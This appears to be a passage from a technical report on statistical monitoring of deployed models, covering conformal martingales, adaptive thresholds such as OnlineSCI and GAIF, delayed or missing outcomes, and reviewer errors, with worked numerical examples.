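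Operators can test for drift before releasing a planned update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Benign updates to the model changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, although the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. Checking the ranking therefore missed most of the damaging updates, while estimating the false positive rate on trusted harmless prompts caught most of them. This works for misuse monitors because a harmless prompt stays harmless after an update. A monitor for wrong answers needs new labels because the updated system may answer differently.

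### Betting against the calibration

An operator who repeats a statistical test every day will eventually get a false warning. A conformal test martingale avoids this by treating the check as a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth after each case by:

1 + ε × (p − 0.5)

Setting ε = −1 bets on small p-values. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one of 0.9 by 0.6. If the p-values are uniform and independent, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

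After the half-deviation shift in the running example, this bet would typically multiply the wealth by 1.1 per normal case, bringing it to 100 after about 50 cases. But the wealth shrinks by about 4% per case when there is no shift. After a stable month of 30,000 cases, the bet would need about two weeks of outcomes after the shift just to recover its losses.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona solve this by dividing the starting wealth among many bettors who start at different times. A bettor who starts just after the change has lost nothing, and the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the stable period's length. By the same rough calculation, detection would take about 160 normal cases. On synthetic and image data with 4,000 to 8,000 stable cases before the change, their method detected the change two to five times faster than earlier martingales.

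The operator can still get independent p-values for this check by waiting for the outcomes, then going through the normal cases in order and ranking each one against those before it. But cases from after a change join the comparison set and make later ones look ordinary. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a fixed comparison set. Betting directly on p-values from a fixed set causes too many false warnings, because every bet benefits from the same errors in the set, so the paper's method subtracts an allowance for those errors from each bet.

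With 2,222 normal cases and 90% confidence, a standard version of the allowance prevents this test from detecting any change of less than 0.026 in the average p-value, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.09 standard deviations. The false alarm share could therefore stay near 14% without being detected by this test.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the allowance with an exact calculation. With n calibration cases, if nothing has changed, the probability that case t takes a given place in the ranking is:

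(1 + number of earlier cases in that place) / (n + t)

This rule explains the doubled chance of a second false alarm described earlier. A bettor who uses these probabilities can bet on any feature of the ranking, as long as the feature is chosen in advance. Kuang and Xia use one feature for shifts up or down and another for changes in spread. In their experiments, the method of Shaer and colleagues almost never detected changes in spread. For an alarm monitor, a feature that concentrates on the highest scores would probably be more useful than either.

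Martingales can also help operators identify what changed. Prinster and colleagues run one on the inputs alone and another on the model's errors, reweighted to allow for mild changes in the inputs. If only the second raises a warning, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. On three datasets, the second detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the error rate. Outcomes arrived without delay in those experiments, so the operator in the running example would have to wait another 30,000 cases.

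A warning still doesn't show how many alarms are false, and the tests can miss harmful shifts. In simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), only a small fraction of conformal martingales detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Software for these tests is easy to find. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* describes one version that mainly detects an excess of small p-values and another that detects more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a package that leaves the response, such as retraining or recalibration, to the operator.

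### Measuring the false alarm share itself

The most direct check is to count how many recent alarms were false. It works with alarm-only feedback, but it needs enough alarms to be informative. These are typical results in the running example:

| Outcomes from | Alarms | False | 95% interval for the false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week without drift | 31 | 3 | 3% to 25% |
| One month without drift | 135 | 13 | 6% to 16% |
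| One week after a shift of half a standard deviation | 73 | 34 | 36% to 58% |

A large shift is obvious within a week of outcomes. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which raises the false alarm share to 14%, would take several months to distinguish from chance. The intervals are calculated as if alarms were independent, so an operator should count each known cluster of alarms as one.

The count should cover only recent alarms, since a long average can hide a bad month.

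Counting alarms and checking p-values work best together. If too many alarms are false and the p-values of normal cases are no longer uniform, the calibration set is probably out of date. If those p-values still look uniform, including at the lowest levels, the excess false alarms may be due to chance, or the monitor may be using budget left over from a burst of true alarms. A rule can also lower the threshold automatically after confirmed false alarms, but this changes the rule's guarantee.

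### When people react to the monitor

People who learn what triggers an alarm may change their behaviour, and Leong lists deliberate adaptation among the causes of drift in safety classifiers. If fraudsters make their payments look ordinary, the monitor catches fewer of those payments. The mFDR guarantee still holds, but the proof of FDR control no longer applies because an alarm on one case now affects the scores of later failures.

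Honest users' reactions can do more harm to the guarantee. Suppose a shop's monitor holds a legitimate payment, and the customer retries from another device, which looks even more suspicious. The false alarm has raised the threshold just as another normal case with a high score arrives. Someone could do the same deliberately, submitting harmless cases that look suspicious to overwhelm the reviewers. Testing each customer's attempts as one group, as described earlier for clusters, limits the damage.

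## Lowering the threshold when false alarms are confirmed

GAIF never lowers its threshold in response to a false alarm, however many reviewers confirm. Another family of methods becomes stricter after each confirmed false alarm and slightly more lenient after each correct alarm. These methods don't need valid p-values, and their guarantee holds for any stream of data.

### Adaptive conformal inference

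The idea comes from adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 for forecasts. The forecaster gives a set of plausible outcomes, such as a range of electricity prices, and wants the set to miss the truth only a share α of the time. ACI adjusts a level a_t, where a higher level gives a narrower set:

a_(t+1) = a_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.09 and a hit raises it by 0.01, so the level holds steady only if one forecast in ten misses.

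The proof needs only arithmetic. A level below 0 gives a set that contains every outcome, so it can't miss, while a level above 1 gives an empty set, which always misses. In both cases the next update moves the level back toward the range from 0 to 1, so it never gets far outside it. The excess number of misses, multiplied by γ, equals the total change in the level, so the excess can't keep growing over time.

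El Halabi and Brandt (2026) restate the resulting bound in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ) / (γ × T). With a starting level a_1 of 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 10/T, or one percentage point after 1,000 forecasts.

ACI can't directly control the share of alarms that are false, because it averages errors over all cases. In the running example, with the threshold fixed at 0.05, false alarms make up fewer than 5% of cases but 75% of alarms.

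### The OnlineSCI rule

*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025; since revised) solves this by updating only after an alarm. Its method, OnlineSCI, starts from an estimate W_t of the probability that case t is a failure. The monitor raises an alarm when W_t is above a cutoff q_t. Raising q_t reduces the number of alarms, as lowering the alarm threshold α_t does in the earlier rules.

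After alarm number j, the cutoff changes as follows:

q_(t+1) = q_t + γ_j × (e_t − α)

Here e_t is 1 if the alarm was false and 0 if it was correct. If the cutoff was already below 0, e_t counts as 1 even if the alarm was correct, which pushes the cutoff back up. The cutoff doesn't change when a case raises no alarm.

The recommended step sizes are γ_j = c × j^(−3/4), where the operator chooses c. They shrink with the number of alarms instead of the number of cases, so a month without alarms doesn't slow later adjustments to the cutoff. Shrinking steps let the cutoff settle. Humbert and colleagues prove that if cases are independent and identically distributed, and the estimates W_t converge to the true probabilities, the chance that the next alarm is false approaches α, except on streams where the cutoff gets stuck too high.

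In the running example, the cutoff would settle at about 0.78. That corresponds to a p-value threshold of about 0.00046, almost exactly the balance level of LORD++. When failures are rare, OnlineSCI therefore catches about 20% of failures in the long run, as LORD++ does. When failures are common, it can catch more failures than LORD++, because LORD++ then keeps the false alarm share well below the target.

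The following example uses α = 0.1, a starting cutoff of 0.4 and c = 0.5:

| Alarm | Outcome | Step size | Change | New cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.500 | −0.050 | 0.350 |
| 2 | correct | 0.297 | −0.030 | 0.320 |
| 3 | false | 0.219 | +0.197 | 0.518 |
| 4 | correct | 0.177 | −0.018 | 0.500 |
| 5 | false | 0.150 | +0.135 | 0.635 |
| 6 | correct | 0.130 | −0.013 | 0.622 |

A third of these alarms were false, and the monitor has become much stricter. It will raise a seventh alarm only if the estimated failure probability is above 62%. If the steps were equal, nine correct alarms would cancel the effect of one false alarm. Because the steps shrink, it would have taken about 28 correct alarms in a row to undo the effect of alarm 3 alone.

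### The bound on the realised share

With step sizes that never increase, Humbert and colleagues prove that after N alarms:

FDP ≤ α + (1 + γ_1) / (N × γ_N)

This limits the realised share of false alarms, whereas GAIF limits only its expected value. The limit holds for every sequence of cases, including drifting, clustered or adversarial ones. The proof uses the same arithmetic as the one for ACI.

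The second term shrinks as alarms accumulate. With c = 1 it equals 2/N^(1/4), which shrinks very slowly. The table compares these steps with a constant step of 0.1, for a target of 10% and the running example's 4.5 alarms a day.

| Alarms | Time needed | Bound with steps j^(−3/4) | Bound with a constant step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 days | 85% | 32% |
| 500 | 16 weeks | 52% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 3 years | 34% | 10.2% |

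With the recommended steps, guaranteeing a false alarm share of 11% would take 1.6 billion alarms. The realised share usually gets close to the target much sooner, but an operator who counts on this is relying on the data staying stable. Lu and colleagues describe OnlineSCI's control of the false alarm share as asymptotic, and that description is fair for any monitor that raises only a few alarms a day.

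Some remainder is unavoidable. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies forecasters who must keep their misses within a quota of one in ten at every moment. They can meet it only if their first nine prediction sets include every possible outcome. A monitor can't build up room for errors in this way, because it can be sure of avoiding a false alarm only by staying silent, and silence adds nothing to the count of alarms. A quota of one false alarm in ten, enforced at every moment, would therefore never allow a first alarm.

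### When the monitor stops for good

The estimated probability W_t can't exceed 1, so a cutoff of 1 or more stops all alarms. Without alarms there are no updates, so the monitor stays silent permanently. Humbert and colleagues call this state "frozen" and prove that no useful rule of this kind can guarantee that it never happens while keeping a bound that holds for arbitrary streams.

A single false alarm can push the cutoff above 1, the highest value a probability estimate can take. In the main simulation, where c = 1 and the cutoff starts at 0.5, a false first alarm raises it to 1.4. About 3% of first alarms in that simulation would be false even with perfect probability estimates.

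A constant step gives a better bound but makes freezing more likely later. In the running example, three false alarms in a row would raise the cutoff from 0.78 to 1.05. If the stream contained no failures, the monitor would freeze after about eight weeks on average.

Humbert and colleagues recommend restarting a frozen monitor with settings chosen from all the data so far. The bound then applies to each run separately, so every restart brings back the large early remainder. In their simulations of 1,000 streams for each of 1,000 combinations of settings, monitors froze more often with large steps and, in general, with low starting cutoffs.

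To choose settings in advance, they replay past labelled cases and pick the steps that catch the most failures while keeping the false alarm share below 1.2 times the target. They tested this on 500 past cases. In the running example, that many cases would contain about ten failures, so an operator would need a much longer history.

Some targets are also impossible to meet. If even the most suspicious cases have only an 85% chance of being failures, no cutoff can bring the long-run false alarm share below 15%. A monitor with a 10% target would keep raising its cutoff until it froze.

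### The published experiments

In the main simulation, 20% of cases were non-null and the target false alarm share was 10%. Each case had two measurements, both centred on 0 for null cases and on 3 for non-null ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A random forest estimated the probability that a case was non-null. One version trained it once on 100 labelled cases, and the other retrained it after every case.

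The false alarm share approached 10% in both versions. The cutoff converged to the best possible value with retraining, but to a different value without it. With retraining, the monitor also caught nearly as many non-null cases as a rule that used the true probabilities. Results with retraining were similar on five other simulated streams.

This problem was easy because the two groups were about 4.2 standard deviations apart. The best rule at a 10% target would catch about 99% of the non-null cases, compared with only 20% in the running example.

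A second experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, with cars and trucks as the null cases and cats as the non-null ones. Humbert and colleagues trained a neural network on 15,000 images and then tested a stream of 3,000. OnlineSCI kept the false alarm share near 10%. In their illustration with 20 images, OnlineSCI made eight discoveries, one of them false, while LORD++, SAFFRON and GAIF's LORD version made no discoveries.

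The comparison provides little evidence about how well the thresholds perform, because the other rules had almost no chance of flagging anything with the p-values they were given. In the main simulation, the calibration set contained only null cases from the stream itself. At case t, such a set has at most t − 1 members, so an ordinary conformal p-value can't be below 1/t. Humbert and colleagues' explanation of the image results suggests the same shortage of calibration cases there.

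The weights in LORD++ never increase and add up to 1, so the weight for case t is at most 1/t. Before the first alarm, the threshold is therefore at most s_0/t, where s_0 is the starting budget. With s_0 no higher than the target of 0.1, LORD++ could not have raised a first alarm on any data unless random tie-breaking produced a small enough p-value.

Refunds wouldn't have helped GAIF on the 20 images either, because it couldn't have raised an alarm using ordinary p-values. With a starting budget of 0.05 and weights of j^(−1.6), its threshold stays at or below 0.022 until the first alarm, and the smallest ordinary p-value after 20 images is 0.05. A fairer comparison would have set aside for calibration some of the 15,000 training images, about 10,000 of which were cars or trucks.

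### What late outcomes do to the bound

OnlineSCI assumes that the operator learns each case's outcome before the next decision. Several papers show what happens to ordinary ACI when outcomes arrive late.

El Halabi and Brandt split the stream into interleaved sequences, much as Lu and colleagues do for conformal p-values. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests the same split for a related method. The remainder grows in proportion to the number of sequences. At the running example's forecast rate, with about 30,000 sequences and a step of 0.1, the remainder would take 82 years to fall to one percentage point.

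Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, get a better result by keeping a single sequence and applying each update when its outcome arrives. If at most P forecasts await an outcome at any time, the remainder after T forecasts is at most:

(1/γ + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × P) / T

In the same example, this falls to one percentage point in about 15 years. Parts of the error bound in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also grow in proportion to the longest delay.

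Research on online learning with delays usually measures regret, the extra loss compared with the best single action in hindsight. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) shows how regret depends on the delay and on the number of outcomes a system can track at once. But a regret bound doesn't directly limit the share of false alarms. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that even for ACI, Gibbs and Candès proved their guarantee separately from the regret of the underlying algorithm.

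None of these results covers a monitor that updates only after alarms, but the argument of Wang and colleagues can be adapted to that case. The derivation below is this report's own, not a published theorem. It assumes a constant step γ and a starting cutoff between 0 and 1. P is now the largest number of alarms awaiting an outcome at any time.

1. Once the cutoff reaches 1, the monitor raises no new alarms. Only the outcomes of at most P earlier alarms can push it higher, each by at most γ × (1 − α). The cutoff therefore never exceeds 1 + γ × (1 − α) × P.
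2. Every outcome that has arrived moved the cutoff up by γ × (1 − α) or down by γ × α, except that a cutoff below 0 always moved up. Among alarms with known outcomes, the number of false ones therefore exceeds a share α by at most 1/γ + (1 − α) × P.
3. At most P alarms still await an outcome. If all of them are false, they add another (1 − α) × P to the excess.
4. Dividing by the total number of alarms N gives the bound:

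FDP ≤ α + [1/γ + 2 × (1 − α) × P] / N

The bound depends on the number of alarms awaiting an outcome, not the number of cases. In the running example, about 135 alarms are waiting at any time, compared with about 30,000 cases. With a step of 0.1, the bound is 61% after 500 alarms and 15% after 5,000. If outcomes arrived instantly, it would be 12% and 10.2%.

Checking alarms faster helps a great deal. If reviewers settled every alarm within a day, only about five would be waiting, and the bound after 500 alarms would be about 14%. The outcomes of all the other cases could still take a month without changing this bound, because OnlineSCI doesn't need them if the score is fixed.

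The figure of 135 isn't guaranteed, since a burst of alarms would raise it. An operator who wants a firm limit can pause new alarms whenever, say, 150 are waiting. The derivation still holds, because it allows the monitor to withhold alarms for any reason, but the monitor would miss failures during the pause.

### Too many corrections at once

A delay also makes freezing more likely, because many corrections for the same problem arrive too late to adjust. Suppose normal scores in the running example shift by half a standard deviation. The monitor then raises about 2.4 false alarms and 4 correct ones a day. For 30 days the cutoff stays near 0.78, because all the outcomes that arrive are from before the shift.

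After that, with a step of 0.1, each day's outcomes raise the cutoff by about 0.18. It passes 1 on the second day, and the rest of the month's outcomes raise it to about 6. The right cutoff for the changed cases would have been about 0.97.

Wang and colleagues warn of this kind of overshoot and suggest a rule of thumb that limits the step to 0.5 divided by the delay. Counting the delay as 135 alarms gives a step of about 0.0037, and the cutoff would take a month to climb to about 0.97. But too many of the alarms during the climb would also be false, and by a rough calculation their outcomes would push the cutoff past 1 the next month. The smaller step also weakens the bound after 5,000 alarms from 15% to 20%. An operator with month-long delays should expect to restart the monitor after any serious drift.

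### Choosing between OnlineSCI and GAIF

OnlineSCI is safer when the p-values may be badly wrong, because GAIF could then keep raising false alarms indefinitely. With a constant step of 0.1 and instant outcomes, OnlineSCI can't raise more than 12 false alarms in a row on any stream. When outcomes are late, alarms still awaiting an outcome add to that limit.

This protection weakens over time with the recommended shrinking steps. After 5,000 alarms, a false alarm moves the cutoff by only 0.0015. Correcting for the half-deviation shift would then take more than 400 further alarms, or over two months, even if outcomes arrived instantly.

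The false alarm share can also be good over the long run but bad for shorter periods. With a constant step of 0.1, a run of 50 correct alarms lowers the cutoff from 0.78 to 0.28. At that cutoff, about 41% of alarms in the running example are false, and it takes about six false alarms to raise it back to 0.78. This resembles the piggybacking seen with LORD++, although OnlineSCI can't save up an unlimited allowance. El Halabi and Brandt look for such periods by reporting the worst error over any 100 or 250 consecutive forecasts. An operator can similarly report the worst false alarm share over a fixed number of consecutive alarms.

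GAIF is better when the operator trusts the calibration set and the monitor raises few alarms. Its guarantee applies from the first alarm, and late outcomes don't weaken it. OnlineSCI suits monitors that raise dozens of alarms a day, if those alarms are checked quickly. At 50 alarms a day with next-day outcomes, a constant step of 0.1 brings the bound to 12% in about three months.

An operator can also combine the two methods, raising an alarm only when the p-value is below GAIF's threshold and the estimated failure probability is above OnlineSCI's cutoff. GAIF must then count only the alarms that the monitor raises. The OnlineSCI bound still holds, because the extra condition can only prevent alarms. GAIF's mFDR guarantee also holds under its usual condition on the p-values, since a normal case is no more likely to trigger an alarm than with GAIF's threshold alone. The proof of full FDR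 control no longer applies, as with any rule that becomes stricter after confirmed false alarms. The combined monitor catches fewer failures than GAIF would with the same thresholds, and it raises no alarms if OnlineSCI freezes.

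## When outcomes are missing, wrong or changed by the alarm

GAIF and OnlineSCI treat each outcome they receive as correct. In practice, nobody checks most of the cases that raise no alarm, reviewers make mistakes, and a shop that blocks a payment never learns whether the customer would have defaulted. Some of these problems only make the monitor catch fewer failures, while others raise the false alarm share above the target.

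### Auditing cases without alarms

An operator whose reviewers check only alarms can't calculate the monitor's power, because the reviewers never see the failures it misses. At its balance level, the monitor in the running example raises about 135 alarms a month, 122 of them correct, and misses another 478 failures among the 29,865 cases without an alarm. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* similarly proves that forecast error rates on cases whose outcomes never arrive can't be calculated without assumptions about why those outcomes are missing.

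A random audit solves this, because chance alone decides which cases get checked. The operator can estimate power in three steps:

1. Have reviewers check a random sample of the month's cases without alarms.
2. Multiply the share of failures in the sample by the number of cases without alarms. This estimates the missed failures.
3. Divide the number of correct alarms by the number of correct alarms plus missed failures.

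In the running example, power is 20%, and typical results would be:

| Cases audited per month | Review time | Failures found | 95% interval for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 hours | 5 | 10% to 43% |
| 1,000 | 250 hours | 16 | 14% to 31% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 hours | 64 | 17% to 25% |

The operator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by checking suspicious cases at a higher rate. About 1,820 of the month's cases without alarms have a p-value of 0.05 or less, and about 360 of these are missed failures. Suppose reviewers check 300 of these cases and 700 of the rest, and the operator scales up the failures found in each group separately. The standard error of the estimated number of missed failures then falls from about 120 to 80. A simple random audit would need about 2,250 cases to do as well.

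To scale up a sample, an operator weights each audited case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a version of adaptive conformal inference that uses the same weights, so an outcome with a 1 in 30 chance of being seen moves the threshold 30 times as far as one that is certain to be seen. An operator could use such a rule to control missed failures as a share of all cases. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives an error bound for a similar rule. Under this bound, seeing only one outcome in 30 adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error after 30,000 cases, provided the outcomes arrive immediately.

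### Calibrating on partly checked cases

Audits can also supply normal cases for the calibration set, but a sample taken only from cases without alarms lacks the highest normal scores, which are the top 0.045% in the running example. A new threshold of 0.00045 would flag the next 0.045% as well, doubling the false alarm rate. To avoid this, the operator should choose the audited cases before looking at their scores, and calibrate on all the normal ones, including any that raised an alarm. An audit of 1,000 cases a month yields about 980 normal cases, so collecting 2,222 takes over two months and 10,200 takes over ten.

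Calibrating on unaudited past cases usually keeps false alarms within the limit, but the monitor detects fewer failures. Although 98% of these cases are normal, the unnoticed failures among them tend to have high scores, which usually makes p-values too large. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found this effect on nine datasets in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*.

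In the running example, the monitor would lose almost all of its power if the calibration set contained the same 2% of failures as the stream. A new case would then be another draw from the same mix, so a share u of all cases would have a p-value of at most u. Each LORD++ test at threshold u would use u of the budget and return only 0.1 × u on average, so the budget would shrink at any threshold.

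Deleting the most suspicious cases without checking them causes the opposite problem, because some are normal and removing them makes the p-values of new cases too small. Bashari and colleagues propose checking the cases with the highest scores and deleting only the confirmed failures. They call this Label-Trim and suggest that about 50 checks may be enough.

That number works well in the running example. A set of 10,200 past cases contains about 204 failures, and about 45 of those are among the 50 highest-scoring cases. Once the operator deletes those 45, p-values up to about 0.0005 are nearly right, a range that includes the balance level of 0.00045. Checking the 50 cases takes 12.5 hours, compared with 2,550 hours for the whole set. Bashari and colleagues prove only approximate control of the false positive rate, so an operator who needs a strict guarantee still needs a fully checked set.

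### When the alarm changes the outcome

Suppose a payment model approves an order, the monitor flags it and the shop cancels it. The customer can't default on a cancelled order, so the records show no loss even if the alarm was correct. If such actions prevent half of the failures the monitor flags, 61 of the 122 correct alarms each month look false. The recorded false alarm share is then 55% instead of about 10%.

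GAIF still works when an action prevents a failure and the case is recorded as normal. If "failure" means a case that would have gone wrong without the action, recording it as normal only means that its charge to the budget is not refunded. The 61 missing refunds total less than 0.03 a month, while the alarms add about 13.5 to the budget.

OnlineSCI does badly because it responds to the recorded share of false alarms. Half of the correct alarms are recorded as false even at the strictest cutoff, so the rule can't reach its 10% target and keeps raising the cutoff until it freezes.

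Prevented failures also distort the calibration set. If the operator calibrates on a month of recorded outcomes, the 61 prevented failures count as normal cases with very high scores. This increases a p-value of 0.00045 to about 0.0025, so the monitor raises far fewer alarms. Excluding every case on which someone acted would also remove the actual false alarms, which would double the false alarm rate as before.

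Hospitals have the same problem with the outcomes their models predict. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TREWS, an early warning system for sepsis. Clinicians are more likely to give antibiotics to patients with a high predicted risk, which can prevent the septic shock that the model predicted. The hospital could look only at untreated patients, but they mostly have low predicted risks. Feng and colleagues show that tracking the error rate in this group can greatly delay the discovery that a model has become less accurate.

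The clinical studies consider three remedies:

- **Randomise the treatment.** The hospital assigns treatment with known probabilities and weights each outcome by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment the patient received.
- **Estimate the probabilities.** The hospital first observes how clinicians respond to the model, then uses the same weights. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment.
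- **Compare patients with the same predicted risk.** The hospital checks whether untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, for example, have the outcome 30% of the time. This can reveal a change in the model's accuracy if treatment decisions at a given predicted risk are unrelated to what would happen without treatment, or if the resulting bias stays constant.

Weighting works worst when clinicians follow the model most closely. Feng and colleagues simulated this case, and the weighted procedure had zero power even when they supplied the true treatment probabilities, because some patients had almost no chance of going untreated and their weights were extreme. In a test on real surgical records, the researchers couldn't use weighting at all because the treatment probabilities were unknown.

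In the readmission study described earlier, Feng and colleagues compared six procedures, half of them with randomised treatment, in 12 simulated settings. Checking for overconfident predictions was consistently the most powerful of the approaches that allowed for the effect of treatment. Randomising helped only when the change affected patients who had a follow-up appointment. A procedure that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest, but partly because follow-up appointments prevented readmissions, which made the predictions look less accurate as soon as the hospital started using the model.

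These procedures test a model's overall performance, but an operator can also randomise which individual alarms it acts on. Suppose the shop takes no action on a random tenth of its alarms. After a year it has about 162 outcomes unaffected by its own actions, including 16 false alarms, which gives a 95% interval of 6% to 15% for the false alarm share. However, it also lets through about six failures a month that it could have prevented.

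The share left alone can't be too small. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts whose outcomes depend on the action the system takes. When the system could choose an action with a probability as low as 0.1%, prediction sets meant to cover 90% of that action's outcomes covered only about 42%. Coverage can still look correct on the outcomes the system observed. The paper's weighted correction needs a known minimum probability for each action, and 1% was a practical minimum in the setting tested.

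A hospital often can't withhold treatment just to find out whether an alarm was false. For some systems, the operator can avoid this problem by judging the AI's output instead of the later outcome. If an expert corrects an AI-written report after an alarm, the original draft still shows whether the AI was wrong, so the operator should keep it.

An alarm can also make a normal case look like a failure. Feng and colleagues note that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whose predicted risk was high. GAIF then returns budget that it should have kept.

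### How much reviewers' mistakes matter

Reviewers can cause the same error by confirming a normal case as a failure. Lu and colleagues assume that outcomes are correct and give no bound for mistakes, but a bound follows from their spending limit. Let ε be an upper limit on the chance that a normal case is recorded as a failure, given everything known before the test. Let C be the sum of the thresholds used on cases that are truly normal, and B the part of C that GAIF returns by mistake.

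1. As in the original proof, the expected number of false alarms is at most E[C]. The p-value condition must now hold given the recorded outcomes.
2. GAIF's limit still applies to the charges it hasn't returned, so C − B ≤ α × max(R(t), 1).
3. GAIF sets each threshold before anyone records the outcome, so E[B] ≤ ε × E[C].
4. Taking expectations in step 2 and combining it with step 3 gives (1 − ε) × E[C] ≤ α × E[max(R(t), 1)]. Therefore:

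mFDR(t) ≤ α / (1 − ε)

With a target of 10%, the limit rises to 10.5% if 5% of normal cases are recorded as failures, and to 12.5% if 20% are. The full FDR has the same limit under GAIF's usual conditions if the recording mistakes are also independent of the p-values and of one another.

The excess is even smaller when reviewers check only alarms, because a normal case must trigger a false alarm before anyone can confirm it by mistake. At a threshold of 0.00045, ε is at most 0.00045 even if reviewers confirm every alarm without reading it, so the limit stays almost exactly 10%.

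Careless approval does more harm through its effect on the calibration set. If reviewers approve half of the false alarms and the operator leaves those cases out of the next calibration set, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.00045 rises by about 50%, and it doubles if reviewers approve all of them.

The opposite mistake, recording a failure as normal, doesn't raise GAIF's false alarm share. The case keeps its charge, which reduces power very little when failures are rare. If the case enters the calibration set, it usually makes later p-values too large, which can reduce power much more.

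OnlineSCI is sensitive to both mistakes. Suppose reviewers accept a share a of false alarms as correct and reject a share b of correct ones. If the rule holds the recorded false alarm share at α, the true share is:

(α − b) / (1 − a − b)

If the target is 10% and reviewers accept half of the false alarms as correct, the true false alarm share rises to 20%. If they instead reject 5% of correct alarms, the true share falls to about 5%, and the monitor is stricter than necessary. If they reject more than 10% of correct alarms, no cutoff can meet the target and the monitor eventually freezes. A second, independent review of a random sample of alarms would show roughly how often reviewers disagree, but not who is right.

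### When some outcomes arrive sooner than others

Failures are often identified before normal cases are, as with hospital readmissions. GAIF allows for this as long as the timing provides no information about the scores of later normal cases.

OnlineSCI can produce far too many false alarms if it applies outcomes as they arrive. Suppose the operator learns about correct alarms the same day and about false ones after 30 days. The run of 50 correct alarms described earlier, after which about 41% of alarms are false, would take only about 12 days, because no false alarm would count against the cutoff in that time. Holding every outcome until 30 days after its alarm prevents this. Calculations of the false alarm share should also include only alarms at least 30 days old.

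Early outcomes can also bias the calibration set if some normal cases take longer to confirm than others. Suppose 80% of a shop's reliable customers pay within a week, and the other 20% account for 60% of the highest normal scores. If the shop calibrates after one week, its set contains only the fast payers, who reach those scores half as often as reliable customers overall. The false alarm rate is then about twice what it should be. The shop should wait until all the orders from a given day have had the full payment period, then add that day's normal cases to the set at the same time.

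Many operators treat a case as normal if nobody reports a problem, which is fairly safe in alarm monitoring. GAIF keeps the charge for the case, as it would if the outcome were unknown. If reviewers have checked every alarm correctly, any failures left in the calibration set score below the alarm cutoff. At a steady threshold of 0.00045, p-values up to the threshold therefore stay nearly right. But a p-value that should be 0.001 becomes about 0.0025, so the monitor gains less if its threshold later rises.

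Silence is more dangerous in release monitoring, where the null hypothesis is that the output is bad. If nobody complains about a bad report, the operator counts it as good and GAIF returns its charge. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.2, 40% of the bad reports the hospital releases draw no complaint. Then ε is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the mFDR limit rises from 10% to 10.9%. The missing complaints also keep the most convincing bad reports out of the calibration set. Even if experts check every report the hospital holds back, a threshold of 0.2 recalculated from that set would release about 26% of bad reports instead of 20%.

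### Methods designed for partial feedback

Some recent decision rules account for missing outcomes. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) considers a language model that answers only when its confidence score is high enough. The user marks each answer as right or wrong, but nobody learns whether a withheld answer would have been right. The aim is to limit the share of given answers that are wrong, which is the FDP in release monitoring. The paper's method, ExAUL, picks at random from 1,000 possible thresholds and gradually picks the better-performing ones more often.

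ExAUL learns about many thresholds from one response. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. Suppose an answer has a confidence score of 0.7 and the user marks it as wrong. ExAUL would have released that answer at any threshold up to 0.7, so it updates all of them. If it withholds the answer, it updates every threshold above 0.7, because it would have withheld the answer at any of those.

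The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, even from a user who adapts to the system. After 30,000 questions, if the model answers 80% of them, the share of its answers that are wrong exceeds the target by at most about nine percentage points, with 90% confidence. The bound is too loose to be useful for rare alarms, because it grows as the share of cases the system acts on shrinks. A monitor that flags 0.45% of cases would need about 670 million cases to bring the bound down to ten points.

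In a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4, ExAUL reduced the share of wrong answers to about 11% after 15,000 questions, against a target of 10%. The share was about 19% when the model answered everything. An average can hide higher error rates on some types of question. On mixed streams from two question sets, about 16% to 21% of answers were wrong on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one.

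The main experiments used feedback from a smaller AI model instead of users. The model agreed with human judgments on 91.7% of about 4,300 responses. If it disagreed with people equally often on the answers ExAUL released, the true error share could be anywhere from about 2% to 18% when the recorded share was 10%.

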